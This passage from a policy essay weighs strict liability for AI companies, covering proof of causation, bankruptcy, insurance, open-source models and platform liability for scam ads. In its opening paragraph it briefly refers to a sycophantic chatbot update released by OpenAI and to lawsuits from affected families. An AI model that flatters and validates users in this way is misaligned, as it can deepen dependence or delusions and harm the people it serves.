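Strict liability also saves courts from deciding which tests a careful company would have run, a subject the company knows far more about than they do. OpenAI could argue that it followed its normal process before releasing its sycophantic update. The families suing it could reply that Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy more than two years earlier. Under strict liability, neither argument would affect whether OpenAI had to pay.

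Victims would still have to prove that the chatbot caused the harm. If only half of Acme's victims could do so, Acme would owe $6 million and the release would be profitable after all. The need for proof seriously weakens liability for dependence and delusions, which have many causes and develop over months. Causation is easier to prove for scam ads, where a bank transfer follows a particular ad, or for a break-in that leaves a record of what an agent did.

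A company may also be unable to pay. Kahn's newsletter reported that Character.AI had filed for bankruptcy by mid-October 2026. People with claims against a bankrupt company may recover only part of what a court awards them. A much richer company would have the same problem if its model caused a disaster that cost more than the company was worth. Lawmakers could require insurance, which would give insurers their own reason to check a model before release. But insurers may not know how to price a risk with so little history.

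Kahn raises two further objections. Strict liability could curtail open-source AI, because a developer who lets anyone download a model can't control what people do with it, and often earns nothing from their use. It could also push AI companies into their customers' markets. If Acme has to pay for mistakes that a law firm makes with its model, it may prefer to sell legal services itself so that it can supervise the work.

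Strict liability might also lead Acme to stop offering emotional support altogether, even if the support helped more people than it hurt. Acme would pay for every harm but receive only part of the benefit, since some users gain much more from a chatbot than they pay. For example, a person who can't afford a therapist may find some comfort in talking to it.

These objections are weaker for scam ads than for chatbots. The platform takes money from the advertiser, can refuse the ad, and can find out who placed it. The victim's loss can also be measured in dollars. Lawmakers could therefore start by making platforms repay losses caused by ads from advertisers the platforms hadn't verified. Unlike Taiwan's fines, that rule would compensate the victims, and it would make platforms pay more for the scams that do the most damage.
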